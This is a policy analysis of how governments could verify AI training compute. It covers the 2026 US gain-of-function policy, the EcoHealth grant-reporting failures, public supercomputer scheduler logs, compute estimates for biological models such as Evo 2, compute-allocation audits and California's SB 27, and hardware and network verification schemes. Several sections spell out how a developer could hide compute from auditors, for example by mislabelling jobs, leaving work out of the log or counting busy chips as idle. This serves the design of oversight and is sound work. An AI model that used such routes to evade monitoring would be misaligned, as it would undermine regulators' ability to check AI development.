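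Butler Snow's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm's summary, explains that the policy covers laboratory work resulting from computational design but generally not purely computational work. Suppose a university team trains a model on virus genomes and uses it to design a more transmissible virus. The policy doesn't prohibit this unless a foreign institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. If the team then proposes to build the virus, the prohibition applies.

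The policy has no compute threshold and does not require disclosure of a model's training compute. But its definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, so the team would probably still have to attest that its project was not dangerous gain-of-function research. The agency would then have a proposal on file describing the model, but would not necessarily know the model's size or capabilities.

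Starting oversight at the laboratory is defensible, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone. It also lets an outside party check some of the work, because few laboratories make all their own DNA, and a company that receives an order can compare the sequence with those of known pathogens. According to Harvard Medical School, guidance that NIH issued in November 2026 says federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy by 13 July 2027. Like a cloud provider, the supplier then has records that the researcher did not write.

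The weakness is that once a team publishes a model's parameters, someone with no federal grant can use the model to design a pathogen and order the DNA from a supplier that does not screen orders. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and others signed a letter asking Congress to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, according to Nextgov.

### A tenfold limit in a grant

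The 2026 policy includes no numerical limit on what an altered pathogen may do. An earlier NIH grant included one, and its history shows how a threshold can fail when the same party measures the result and has to report it.

In 2014, NIH awarded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, a grant to study the risk of coronaviruses spreading from bats to people. EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Later that year, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, and in May 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied to its work on altered coronaviruses.

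EcoHealth replied that the viruses were highly unlikely to be able to cause disease. It also proposed a safeguard that it would have to apply to its own work. If an altered virus grew faster than certain benchmarks, EcoHealth would immediately stop all experiments with it and inform NIH. NIH accepted this and decided that the pause did not apply, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department.

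For the grant's fifth year, which began in June 2018, the terms required immediate notice if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the level of the natural strain (one log). Like crossing a compute threshold, exceeding this limit would have prompted a closer look, possibly including a review by HHS, but would not have proved that the virus was dangerous.

#### What arrived late

EcoHealth's fifth-year report was due at the end of September 2019, but NIH did not receive it until 3 August 2021. NIH concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the limit. EcoHealth had sent no separate notice. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiment was associated with the virus that causes COVID-19.

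NIH was also at fault. Its rules required it to follow up on a missing report within 30 days, but the auditors found no evidence that NIH asked for this one until July 2021. NIH had also never explained how soon EcoHealth had to file an "immediate" report.

EcoHealth disputed the main findings:

- It said staff had uploaded the report in July 2019, but the system locked them out because NIH had renewed the grant, and NIH did not answer their questions.
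- It said it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, which it submitted on time in 2018.
- It said the amended terms did not contain the phrase "immediately notify" and gave no deadline.
- It said NIH had misinterpreted the experiment, which did not show enhanced growth of the kind that would need further review.

The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth started the online report and contacted NIH about it in July 2019. They found no evidence that it had finished uploading the report or told NIH about trouble with the system. NIH could not determine whether the fourth-year report described the same experiment. The auditors agreed with NIH that a yearly progress report is not immediate notice. They did not assess the science, so their audit does not show whether the virus crossed the limit.

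A limit of one log (a tenfold increase) also needs a fixed method of measurement. If an altered virus reaches 20 times its parent's level on the second day of an infection but only matches it on the sixth, whether it exceeds the limit depends on the day of measurement. Training compute needs fixed counting rules for the same reason.

#### What nobody could obtain

In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for the original laboratory notebooks and electronic files behind the two reports. Those records could have shown whether both reports described the same experiment. EcoHealth asked the Wuhan institute for them but, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General, did not receive them. EcoHealth's contract gave it the right to examine the institute's records, but it had no practical way to enforce that right in China.

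EcoHealth called this finding misleading because NIH had ordered it to stop paying the Wuhan institute 18 months before asking for the notebooks. That order removed EcoHealth's main source of leverage, and by the time of the request the institute was at the centre of an international dispute. This is a fair point about 2021, but EcoHealth's staff had met Wuhan staff in person at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, when relations were good. If the contract had required the institute to send copies of its notebooks as the work went on, EcoHealth would already have had them.

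The auditors could trace even small sums through EcoHealth's accounts, but they could not establish what happened in the most important experiment. They examined 150 transactions worth about $2.6 million and found $89,171 in improper costs, including $5 for an alcoholic drink and $19 overpaid to a consultant. EcoHealth said it had repaid the full amount, though it disagreed about some items.

EcoHealth's missing report was one of many lapses in NIH's oversight of work abroad. A later audit found that NIH had not received 81 of 109 required annual audit reports from foreign grant recipients (The Washington Times, 2023). These were financial audits rather than scientific reports, but the finding shows that the agency often failed to collect documents its own rules required.

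#### The sanctions

NIH first tried to end EcoHealth's grant in April 2020, citing its programme goals. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had given no valid legal ground and had not told EcoHealth of its right to appeal. NIH reinstated the grant that July and suspended it in the same letter. In August 2022, it ended the Wuhan institute's share and imposed conditions on EcoHealth, including reports twice a year and inspections of its partners' facilities every six months.

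HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024 and proposed to debar it, which would make it ineligible for a fixed period. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024) lists evidence including the letters in which NIH asked for the notebooks and an email in which EcoHealth asked Wuhan for them. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) adds a forensic report on the logs of NIH's reporting system. The logs are better evidence of whether EcoHealth was locked out of the system than either side's recollection, though NIH ran the system and wrote the report.

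EcoHealth contested the case and proposed an administrative agreement in September 2024. On 17 January 2025, HHS debarred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's press release *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025). The committee had campaigned for the decision, which came more than five years after the missing report was due.

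The sanction was severe but came far too late to control an experiment. In 2019, NIH could have acted more quickly and with less effort by withholding the next payment until the report arrived. EcoHealth says NIH instead renewed the grant, which EcoHealth's staff took as a sign that they had complied.

The 2026 policy fixes part of this. Its 24-hour deadline is much clearer than "immediately", and institutions must keep the records needed to show compliance. The policy also bars all funding for research in countries of concern, which addresses the problem of notebooks that officials cannot reach. But the laboratory still measures the result and decides whether to report it. A government that wants to rely on a self-reported threshold for AI training would likewise need a fixed measurement method, a short deadline, someone who notices when a report is missing, and records stored where officials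 can get them.

### Public computers

When a government owns the computer, it does not need to ask the researcher how much was used. Three programmes show the range:

- The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource began as a pilot in 2024, led by the National Science Foundation. It gives researchers time on government machines and on services that companies contribute.
- EuroHPC is a joint body of the EU and participating countries that buys supercomputers and shares out time on them.
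- Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the UK's largest public machine for AI research, with about 5,400 Nvidia GH200 chips.

Applicants for a large amount of time on such machines generally describe their project, name the people involved, and state how many chip-hours they need and why. Reviewers mostly judge whether the science is worthwhile and whether the software will run efficiently. A scheduler, which assigns chips to users, then records each job's account, number of chips, and start and end times. When a project has used up its allowance, the operator can stop its jobs or lower their priority.

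#### Would the operator notice a large training run?

At 16-bit precision, a GH200 has about the same peak speed as an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, 5,400 of them together perform

5,400 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s

and would need about 4.7 million seconds, or 54 days, to reach 10^25 FLOP. The table gives the time for other totals.

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Time on the whole machine |
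|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | 13 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | 5.4 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | 54 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | 18 months |

Nobody could train a model above the EU threshold on Isambard-AI without the operator's knowledge. The run would occupy the whole machine for almost eight weeks, or half of it for more than three months, and someone would have had to approve it in advance. Undeclared runs of this size are therefore close to impossible on a public machine of this kind, although they are very hard to find in private data centres.

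President Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models. A project could reach it in 54 days with 54 chips, or 1 per cent of the machine. The scheduler would record the use, but the operator would have no reason to single out that project from dozens of similar size.

A researcher could also split the work across several public machines, as a company might split it across cloud providers. A programme that allocates time on many machines could add up the parts if it tracks which projects belong to the same team.

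The operator of a publicly funded computer can measure utilisation directly instead of relying on a developer's figure. This makes such computers the easiest place to confirm a declared amount of compute.

#### Why a log shows quantity and not purpose

Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Software first converts the training data into numbers, whether it is English text, DNA or weather records. Two jobs that each use 500 chips for ten days can therefore leave almost identical entries in the log, even if one trains a translation model and the other trains a model to design viruses. Users choose the names of their jobs, so a name like "protein_test_3" doesn't prove what a job is for.

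To learn what a project used its computing time for, someone would have to inspect the code and training data. Public operators are well placed to do this because the files are usually on their own storage and their terms of use can allow inspection. But they normally review a project's purpose before the work starts, relying on what the applicant wrote. Afterwards, the project typically submits a report and a list of publications. If a researcher was granted time to study crop genes but used part of it to train a model on virus genomes, the recorded chip-hours would still match the allowance.

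Random spot checks would be a modest improvement. An operator could pick a few large projects each year and ask an expert to compare each project's code and data with its application. Researchers might object to outsiders reading unpublished work, but they already accept financial audits of their grants, and a confidentiality agreement could protect the unpublished material. Companies would object much more strongly to similar checks on their private workloads.

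It is also unclear whether the dual-use rules apply to computer time by itself. The 2026 policy defines an award as "the provision of funds", and time on a public machine may not count. A university that also receives federal life-science grants has to assess all of its life-science research anyway, but a start-up with free computer time and no grant might not have to.

### Biological models and the old threshold of 10^23

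Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, is an example of what the 10^23 threshold would have covered. The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, released it with collaborators in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order that contained the threshold. Its developers published its parameter count and the amount of training data, so anyone can estimate its training compute at six operations per parameter per token, where each token is one letter of DNA. The estimate is approximate because Evo 2's design differs from that of a standard language model.

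| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Compared with 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo (2024) | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About one-eighth |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | About equal |
| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 22 times |

The larger version would have been reportable even if the estimate were ten times too high. It is still far below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds in current laws, so none of those laws would cover it on compute alone. The smaller version is so close to the 10^23 threshold that rounding its parameter count could change whether it was reportable. If it had 6.5 billion parameters instead of exactly 7 billion, the estimate would be 9.4 × 10^22, just under the threshold.

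These estimates are possible because academic developers tend to publish their methods. A company that trained a similar model could withhold the details needed to make them. Repeating the larger version's training would take about 12 days on the whole of Isambard-AI. An operator would therefore notice a run of that size, but would need to know about the data to recognise it as a biological model.

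The type of training data also determined which threshold applied. Under the 2023 order, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP was reportable if the data was mainly biological sequences, but not if it was mainly English text. A verifier could use a chip log to confirm the compute in both cases, but not to tell which threshold applied. A model trained on mixed data would have been even harder to classify, because a developer could add enough ordinary text to argue that the data was no longer mainly biological.

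Compute is also a poor guide to the risk of a particular biological model. Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data, to make it less useful for designing such viruses. Fine-tuning can sometimes undo this kind of safeguard, as AISI found with protein models. Training the larger version of Evo 2 on a billion letters of viral DNA would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. That is 1/400 of the old threshold, or less than a day on eight H100s, which no operator would have reason to question.

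## Auditing how a company divides its compute

The operator of a public supercomputer holds the usage log and usually the project's files, while at a private AI company the developer holds both. Several proposals from 2026 would have the largest developers publish how they divide all their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and have an outside auditor check the figures against internal records.

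A threshold on training compute covers only part of a company's total compute. Under the European guidelines, developers don't count experiments that only teach their staff something. No compute threshold clearly covers the AI agents that now write much of the leading companies' research code. According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" automated AI development. IFP suggests pacing should mean moving chips and staff from the riskiest research to customers, new applications and safety work. To check whether a company has done that, an outsider needs to know how it uses all its chips, not just the size of one training run.

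Anthropic published a rough split of its compute spending in the filing for its stock-market listing. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers. The filing shows that a large developer can sort its compute by purpose. But it gives the split in dollars rather than chip-hours, and a regulator cannot tell from the research total how much went to making models more capable and how much to making them safer.

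### From a log to a published report

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could produce such a split and have it checked. The company first records every workload in a database, with its chip-hours, chip type and time. The entry for a research job also gives its owner, code and datasets, with links to any AI agent that started it or that it started. When a model answers a customer or an employee, the entry gives the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the answers are later used in training. It also includes a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids keeping one.

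The company then has to add up hours from different chips. Dean and Larsen suggest converting them into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, and publishing the conversion rates. The rates affect the measured split because companies often use different chips for different work. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 100,000 newer chips for research. If each newer chip counts as 1.5 H100s, research takes 60 per cent of the company's compute. If each counts as 2.5, research takes 71 per cent.

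Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the workloads by purpose. Dean and Larsen count a workload as capability research if it helps at all to make models more capable, even when it also makes them safer. This covers training, experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, and any use of the company's own models to help with these. The company also estimates how much compute is idle, including spare chips, machines that have broken down and new machines not yet in use.

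The table shows the split in their example of a company that has not slowed its research.

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results later feed into training | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capability work takes 66 per cent of the company's compute if it includes the customer traffic that feeds into training. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, capability work takes 20 per cent and serving customers takes 51 per cent.

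The company would publish its compute split regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Outside researchers could then judge whether the company's idea of safety work matched theirs.

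A third-party auditor would verify the report. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it to a place where false statements have more serious consequences, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers more carefully to avoid signing something untrue.

An outsider cannot assign a company to an oversight tier from these percentages alone. A company that spends 64 per cent of its compute on capability research might have 1,000 chips or a million, so the outsider also needs the total to work out how large a training run could have been.

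### What a random sample can catch

An auditor cannot read every entry in a log of millions of customer requests and thousands of experiments. But a fairly small random sample can reveal whether a company has mislabelled much of its compute, as long as the auditor gives larger jobs a proportionally larger chance of selection.

Suppose a company has filed 5 per cent of its logged compute under the wrong purpose. Each draw then has a 95 per cent chance of missing the problem, and the chance that 60 independent draws all miss it is

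0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

The sample therefore includes at least one misclassified entry about 95 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance for other samples.

| Share of logged compute misclassified | 30 entries | 60 entries | 300 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 95% | More than 99% |
| 2% | 45% | 70% | More than 99% |
| 1% | 26% | 45% | 95% |

Weighting a sample of log entries by compute makes it much more likely to include a large mislabelled job. For example, a log might contain 9,500 customer jobs of 10 chip-hours each and one mislabelled research job of 5,000 chip-hours, which is 5 per cent of the total compute. If every entry were equally likely to be chosen, a sample of 60 would include the research job less than 1 per cent of the time. With weighting, the chance is 95 per cent. The chance of including at least part of the research job would be the same if the company had recorded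 it as 500 small jobs.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every misclassified entry in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, a misclassification rate of 5 per cent is as hard to detect as one of 2.5 per cent, and the chance of detecting it with 60 entries falls to 78 per cent. An auditor who sees only a job's name and a one-line description could easily do worse, so the log needs links to code and data.

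An auditor who finds one bad entry also learns little about the size of the problem. If one entry in a sample of 60 is misclassified, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 9 per cent, and the cause may be an honest disagreement about a borderline project. The auditor would need a larger sample to tell whether the error is isolated or part of a pattern.

Repeated audits help detect small problems that persist. If a company misclassifies 1 per cent of its compute in every report, a single sample of 60 entries will probably miss it. Six fortnightly samples contain 360 entries in total and have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified entry.

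### Compute that never entered the log

An auditor who samples entries from a company's log cannot find a job that the company never logged, however large the sample. A perfect result shows only that the company has labelled its recorded work correctly.

To look for work missing from the log, the auditor needs a separate figure for the company's total compute. Suppose that purchase records and cloud contracts show the equivalent of 500,000 H100s. Over two weeks, these supply 168 million chip-hours, and the log has to account for all of them, including idle ones. If the entries total 150 million, 18 million chip-hours are missing. At 40 per cent utilisation, that is enough for a training run of about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the European threshold.

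An allocation report in chip-hours uses the same unit as the invoices, so a developer cannot attribute a gap between the two to low utilisation, as it could if it had declared a FLOP total.

Chipmakers' sales records show how many chips a company has bought, but not when it switched them on or how many more it rents. Rented chips appear on cloud bills. Electricity bills can help check what share of the chips is idle, because an idle chip uses much less power than a busy one.

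The idle share deserves this attention because chips reported as idle could secretly be in use. In the example of 500,000 chips, 7 per cent idle is about 12 million chip-hours every two weeks, which would be enough to complete a training run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

People without inside access can make a rough estimate of a company's total compute. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) used Anthropic's compute commitments to estimate its power use, and found that the company could emit 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028. According to Downing, Anthropic's filing describes $800 billion of contracts for AI chips. Commitments are a forecast of capacity rather than a measurement of use, so they could reveal that a company's report left out a large part of its computing power, but not that it left out a few per cent.

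None of these records would show work that another company did for the developer on its own chips. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that developers under a compute limit should agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Dean and Larsen propose that each report state that the company is not moving research elsewhere. Neither promise would be easy to check from the log, but a written promise gives prosecutors a specific statement to prove false and employees a specific violation to report.

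### How accurate could an audit be?

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to report how it divides its compute has little reason to cheat. Once a law limits its research, the company can profit from every hour of capability work it labels as something else, so Dean and Larsen expect heavy pressure to misreport the figures.

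An audit can go wrong if the log is incomplete or false, if work takes place outside the company, or if staff misdescribe the purpose of a job. Executives may lie, or employees may hide work from executives. Dean and Larsen also worry about distortions that don't require an explicit lie, such as a gradual drift in what a company calls safety research. Tamper-resistant logging would make entries harder to falsify, but it would not show what a correctly recorded project was for.

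With additional measures, they argue, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under strong pressure. This figure is a projection for a proposed system, not a trial result. If the error is measured as a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 20 per cent for capability research might be using 26 per cent. That is nearly a third more than it declared, but still far below the 66 per cent in the example without a slowdown, so the audit could confirm that the company had changed course.

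The same error is very large compared with a compute threshold. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6 per cent is 60,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could perform 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks and about 7.5 × 10^26 in a year. An allocation audit that worked exactly as Dean and Larsen hope could therefore miss a training run above every threshold now in law. The audit would be good evidence about a company's overall direction, but the authority would still need other evidence about individual models.

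### Is it safety research or capability research?

Many projects improve both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful to customers. A better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning may help detect deception, and the company may then use it to train a stronger model.

Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large capability gains from compute labelled as something else. Counting every mixed project as capability research prevents the most obvious abuse of the label. But under a cap, a safety team whose work also improves capability would compete for chips with teams that work only on capability, and companies might drop the safety project first.

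The AI Futures Project, a research group that favours slowing AI development, doubts that a regulator could separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own research and most of it will probably serve both purposes. It proposes requiring publication instead. Developers would spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else. A company could still use the published share for capability research, but it would fund the work alone and its competitors would get the results free. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work.

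Safety researchers often need to experiment on a company's latest models and software, and publishing that code would give away its most valuable secrets. To avoid this, the company might do its safety research on older or simpler systems, where the results are less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a minimum of 5 per cent, allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors approve further redactions. If the arrangement produced safety results without much capability progress, the minimum could rise to 25 per cent.

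That seems a better use of an auditor than asking them to judge the purpose of thousands of experiments. But it covers only the share of compute that a company says it uses for safety. Someone would still have to confirm that the 70 per cent reported for customers went to them, and the auditor cannot read transcripts for customers whose contracts forbid the company to keep any.

### California's SB 27

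State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. It would have the state limit how companies allocate compute, which would otherwise be something they might disclose. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) examine the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support it and have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors.

The bill applies to any "very large frontier developer", meaning one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Unlike SB 53, the bill has no revenue criterion.

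| Provision | What it would do | Start | Left blank in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research cap | Limit the share of compute that a developer uses for frontier AI research and development | 1 April 2027 | The percentage |
| Waiting period | Delay a developer's use of a new model in its own AI research | 1 April 2027 | The length |
| State powers | Let the Office of Emergency Services slow AI progress in other ways, or set a minimum share of compute for safety | July 2027 | – |
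| Verification | Require independent checks of developers' reports | 1 October 2028 | – |

The research cap covers training, experiments and running AI agents. The waiting period applies to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and starts when the developer last changed the model's parameters. Until it ends, the developer may train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The developer may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use its output to materially improve frontier designs or training methods. Customers could therefore use a model for months before the developer's own research teams could.

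A log like Dean and Larsen's would suit the waiting period. If a developer last changed a model on 1 June and the period were six months, an auditor could search for research jobs that used the model before 1 December. This is simpler than measuring a percentage, because a single clear entry would show a violation. However, the exception for safety work means the auditor would still have to judge what a job was for, and Lifland and colleagues think the definition may be too vague to enforce.

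According to Newsweek, developers would publish a monthly report on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The reports would also describe what the developer's models can do and include employee surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. Lifland and colleagues expect the reports to matter mostly for checking the limits.

The dates do not fit that purpose, because independent verification would begin 18 months after the cap. Until then, the state regulator would have no power to audit. The state would be enforcing a percentage that the developer had calculated itself, unless the Attorney General issued a subpoena.

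The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could choose the method and the assignment of chips to tasks that give the lowest research share, and that companies with many types of chip would have the most freedom to do this. A standard conversion rate set by the state would remove much of that freedom, but someone would have to update it for every new chip.

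The Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply and could seek fines for each day of each violation. The maximum fine is $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on compute in the first half of 2026. A fine of $1 million a day would equal only about 2 per cent of that, so the deterrent effect depends almost entirely on the missing percentage.

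### The arguments over SB 27

Supporters argue that competition stops companies from slowing down on their own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that developers face pressure to "stomp on the gas" and do not take the time for basic safety practices (White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A cap that applied to every leading developer would let each shift chips to safety work without falling behind the others. This argument is strong for companies that California can regulate and weaker for foreign ones. The AI Futures Project replies that slower US progress would also give Chinese companies less to copy or steal.

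Lifland and colleagues think that, on a very optimistic view, the bill could provide about an extra year for safety research and wider agreements. They expect the cap to slow progress immediately and the waiting period to matter more once AI systems do most of the research. They also fear that the bill may come too late, since a start date of 1 April 2027 would be very fast for a legislature whose session begins in earnest in January.

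Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but a year earlier he would not have, because he worried that the state would apply such a law badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking because AI systems may soon be able to improve themselves. Some staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bill. The pseudonymous AI commentator Roon worries about limits set as a fraction of compute but supports other parts of the bill.

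The most direct drawback of a cap is that some research would not happen. If all of Anthropic's research and development had counted towards a cap of 20 per cent in the first half of 2026, the company would have had to move more than $2.6 billion of compute to other uses in six months. It could have recovered some of that money by serving more customers, if there was enough demand. IFP, writing about pacing in general, warns that slower AI development could delay economic growth and new medicines. But it adds that limiting the riskiest research could leave room for fast progress elsewhere. It also says that without a considered plan, politicians might respond to an accident with a cruder measure, such as a ban on data centres.

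IFP would also avoid any regulatory system that officials are likely to misuse, and SB 27 would give the Office of Emergency Services broad powers. The bill may offer some protection against misuse. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit.

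Companies also have reason to worry about trade secrets. Competitors could infer from a published monthly split when a developer was moving chips into research, and so when to expect a new model. The state could reduce this problem by delaying publication for a few months, while the auditor still received the figures immediately. The auditor would also have to see code and data, which are far more sensitive.

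The most detailed objections to the bill come from its supporters. Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. Because training methods keep improving, companies could do their AI research with exempt models and lose little. Smaller companies could also do research with a large developer's newest model, without a waiting period, and the results might reach the developer.

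The exemption also makes the spending test depend on counting training compute, because the $1 billion must be spent on research connected with models above 10^25 FLOP. If a developer says an important model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP, spending on that model doesn't count toward the test and the waiting period doesn't apply to it. Someone would have to check that figure before an auditor could say what share of the company's compute went to frontier research. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

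## Technical means of checking compute without trusting the developer

A developer that falsifies all its records consistently can pass an audit of its training runs or its compute allocation. Researchers have therefore looked for harder-to-fake evidence in the chips, the cables that connect them and the electricity they use. Several methods have worked in tests, but mostly on single chips, small models or simulated data centres.

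### Shavit's design

Much of this work builds on a design by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which takes its title from a language model of 2022. It is meant to show whether anyone has used a large number of AI chips to break a rule on training, and it has three parts:

1. *Chips keep evidence.* From time to time, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) takes a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory and logs a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from data. Anyone who later receives the data can check that it matches the hash, but nobody can work out the data from the hash.
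2. *Developers explain the evidence.* Inspectors read the logs of randomly chosen chips. The developer then has to supply a training transcript, which records the data, settings and intermediate versions of the model, and show that the snapshots fit a declared run.
3. *Authorities track chips.* A directory of chip owners prevents a developer from keeping some of its chips out of the inspectors' sample.

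Suppose a country has a million AI chips and a developer uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for an undeclared run. Inspectors who check 299 randomly chosen chips have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that took part. If the run used only 1,000 chips, they would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Both figures assume that the directory is complete and that every chip in the run logged a snapshot.

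The hashes reveal nothing about the model, but the transcript contains a developer's most valuable secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically proves a statement about data without revealing the data, could protect them. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for large training runs and suggested checking transcripts on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. He left finding an efficient and provably secure method to future work.

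### Re-running part of the training

The usual way to check a transcript is to repeat some of the training. The developer saves checkpoints during training and hands over their hashes before it knows which segments the verifier will examine. The verifier then picks some segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

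This could expose an understated compute total. If a developer hides a third of a training run, its transcript must list fewer steps than the run took, so at some point in the transcript the parameters must change by more than the declared steps can explain.

If a developer has fabricated a tenth of the segments of a training run, re-running 29 segments chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fabricated segment. Random selection is much less likely to catch a developer that fabricates only a few segments, so a verifier should also examine the segments in which the parameters changed most.

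*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) found that re-running caught fabrications about as often as this calculation predicts. It also tested whether statistics about each training step could identify fabricated runs, so that the developer would not have to hand over checkpoints. That failed when the forger copied statistics from a genuine run, and only re-running caught the fabrication. The models tested had at most 500,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. The whole procedure cost 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model again, mostly because the verifier trained its own model for comparison.

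*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to commercial practice by checking the post-training of existing models, including the language model Qwen3, on ten GPUs, the type of chip that most AI developers use. Different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest re-run does not give exactly the same result. The researchers measured these honest differences and rejected anything larger. Their method caught every attack they tried, while rejecting fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest results under fixed settings and at most 1.1 per cent when the settings varied. It added 14.3 per cent to the computation. Keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of 1,996.

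The computation for a similar check on a much larger model should be affordable. Repeating 1 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run would take about 70,000 H100-hours, or roughly $70,000 at Heim and Koessler's low rental price. Secrecy is the greater obstacle, because the verifier needs the checkpoints, data and training method, and Su and colleagues' system does not keep data private in a dispute.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes two ways to protect such secrets. Both sides could build and guard a neutral data centre, or they could use confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets them run code they have both reviewed and learn only the agreed result. The board doubts that confidential computing is secure against every attack a state could mount.

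A verifier can also recompute a sample of the answers a model gave to customers, to check that chips declared as serving customers were doing so. Until recently, a developer could blame any mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce the rounding exactly, which makes that excuse much weaker. However, recomputing answers can test only work the developer has declared.

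### Recording traffic at the edge of a cluster

A secret training run is of little use to a developer if the results cannot leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that records everything passing between a data centre and the outside world:

1. Taps on every data cable copy the traffic.
2. The gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier. The developer keeps the original data.
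3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The developer has to produce the matching data in a secure facility and show that its declared work explains them.

If the developer has misreported one in every thousand records, 3,200 random challenges have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the misreporting, regardless of the total traffic.

The gateway protects trade secrets well. An optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can confirm that only hashes leave the site. Each side needs to trust only its own processors.

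Monitoring at a data centre's gateway gives only indirect evidence about training compute, because it does not capture the traffic between chips. If a developer trained a model in secret and used it only inside the same data centre, any answers that staff used elsewhere would cross the gateway, but the model's parameters never would. Taps inside the data centre would observe training more directly, since the chips in a large run constantly exchange data. But a tap between racks misses traffic within a rack, as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*.

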